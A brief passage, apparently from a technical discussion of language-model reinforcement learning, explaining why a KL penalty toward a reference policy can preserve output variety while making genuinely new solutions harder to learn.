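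These findings can both be right because entropy differs from the range of problems a model can solve. A KL penalty towards the reference policy preserves variety the model already had. But solving a new kind of problem may require answers that the reference policy almost never gives, and the penalty makes those harder to learn.
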